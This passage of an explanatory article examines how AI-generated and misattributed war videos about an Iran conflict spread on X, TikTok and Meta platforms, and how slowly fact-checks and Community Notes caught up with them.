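BBC Verify asked Meta and TikTok whether they would take similar action against paid creators, but neither replied. If Cyabra is even roughly right about TikTok's audience, a rule on X alone could not remove much of the incentive, because the same video can earn money or followers on other platforms.

In March, Meta announced that it had removed 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook pages run by an Iranian operation, Tuquero reported. Their invented owners included an American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist. Meta said it had not yet seen new campaigns linked to the war, but that such operations usually took time to set up. It removed these accounts for hiding who ran them, so the removals did not replace the need for a policy on AI war videos.

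For ordinary false posts, Meta had moved towards crowdsourced notes like X's and reduced its spending on professional fact-checking. Brookings argues that this is a weakness in a crisis. A company can move its own staff to an urgent subject, but it can't make volunteers write and rate notes faster.

Some of the accounts described above, such as those showing weeping American soldiers, were removed or disappeared from TikTok, but only after they had gained millions of views. Cyabra found another account that built a following with harmless videos of children before the war, then switched to war content and gained 17 million views.

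### How far corrections travelled

Nobody has published a count of how many people who saw one of these clips also saw a correction. In *misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war* (Ward, 2026), Marc Owen Jones of Northwestern University in Qatar says that corrections are rarely as widely seen or believed as the original claim. This is plausible, but the article gives no view counts for corrections from this war.

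The timing of the fact-checks supports Jones. The 96_W6 post already had 8 million views when PolitiFact checked it on 2 March, so the fact-check could reach those viewers only after they had seen the post. Malashenko published her check of the skyline clip on 4 March, two days after the first upload and a day after the best-known X post. Both checks were quick for careful verification, but the clips spread faster.

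Community Notes can reach viewers more directly, because a published note appears under the post. A note becomes public only when enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but raters may take hours to agree or never agree at all. A 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of notes never appeared publicly. The study covered notes in general, so the share for war videos could differ.

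Brookings also found that the share of notes that raters found helpful was falling while the share mentioning AI grew. Volunteers had more AI claims to assess, often without the tools to do so. Brookings does not show that the notes mentioning AI caused the decline, and some of the unpublished notes were probably wrong.

Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, shared a clip from the game War Thunder with the words "Bye bye", then deleted it after a published note identified the game, TechBriefly reported. Peter Salasya, a Kenyan member of parliament, posted film of a 2017 explosion in Ukraine, saying it showed an attack on Israel's Dimona nuclear site. His post also received a note, but by then the video had gained hundreds of thousands of views across several accounts.

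A note could also cost a paid creator money. Sarah Rogers, a senior official at the US State Department, praised Bier's rule as a complement to the notes, which she said already reduced the reach and earnings of inaccurate posts. But a note can reduce only the views that come after it, and it does not appear on copies of the video that people download from X and post on TikTok.
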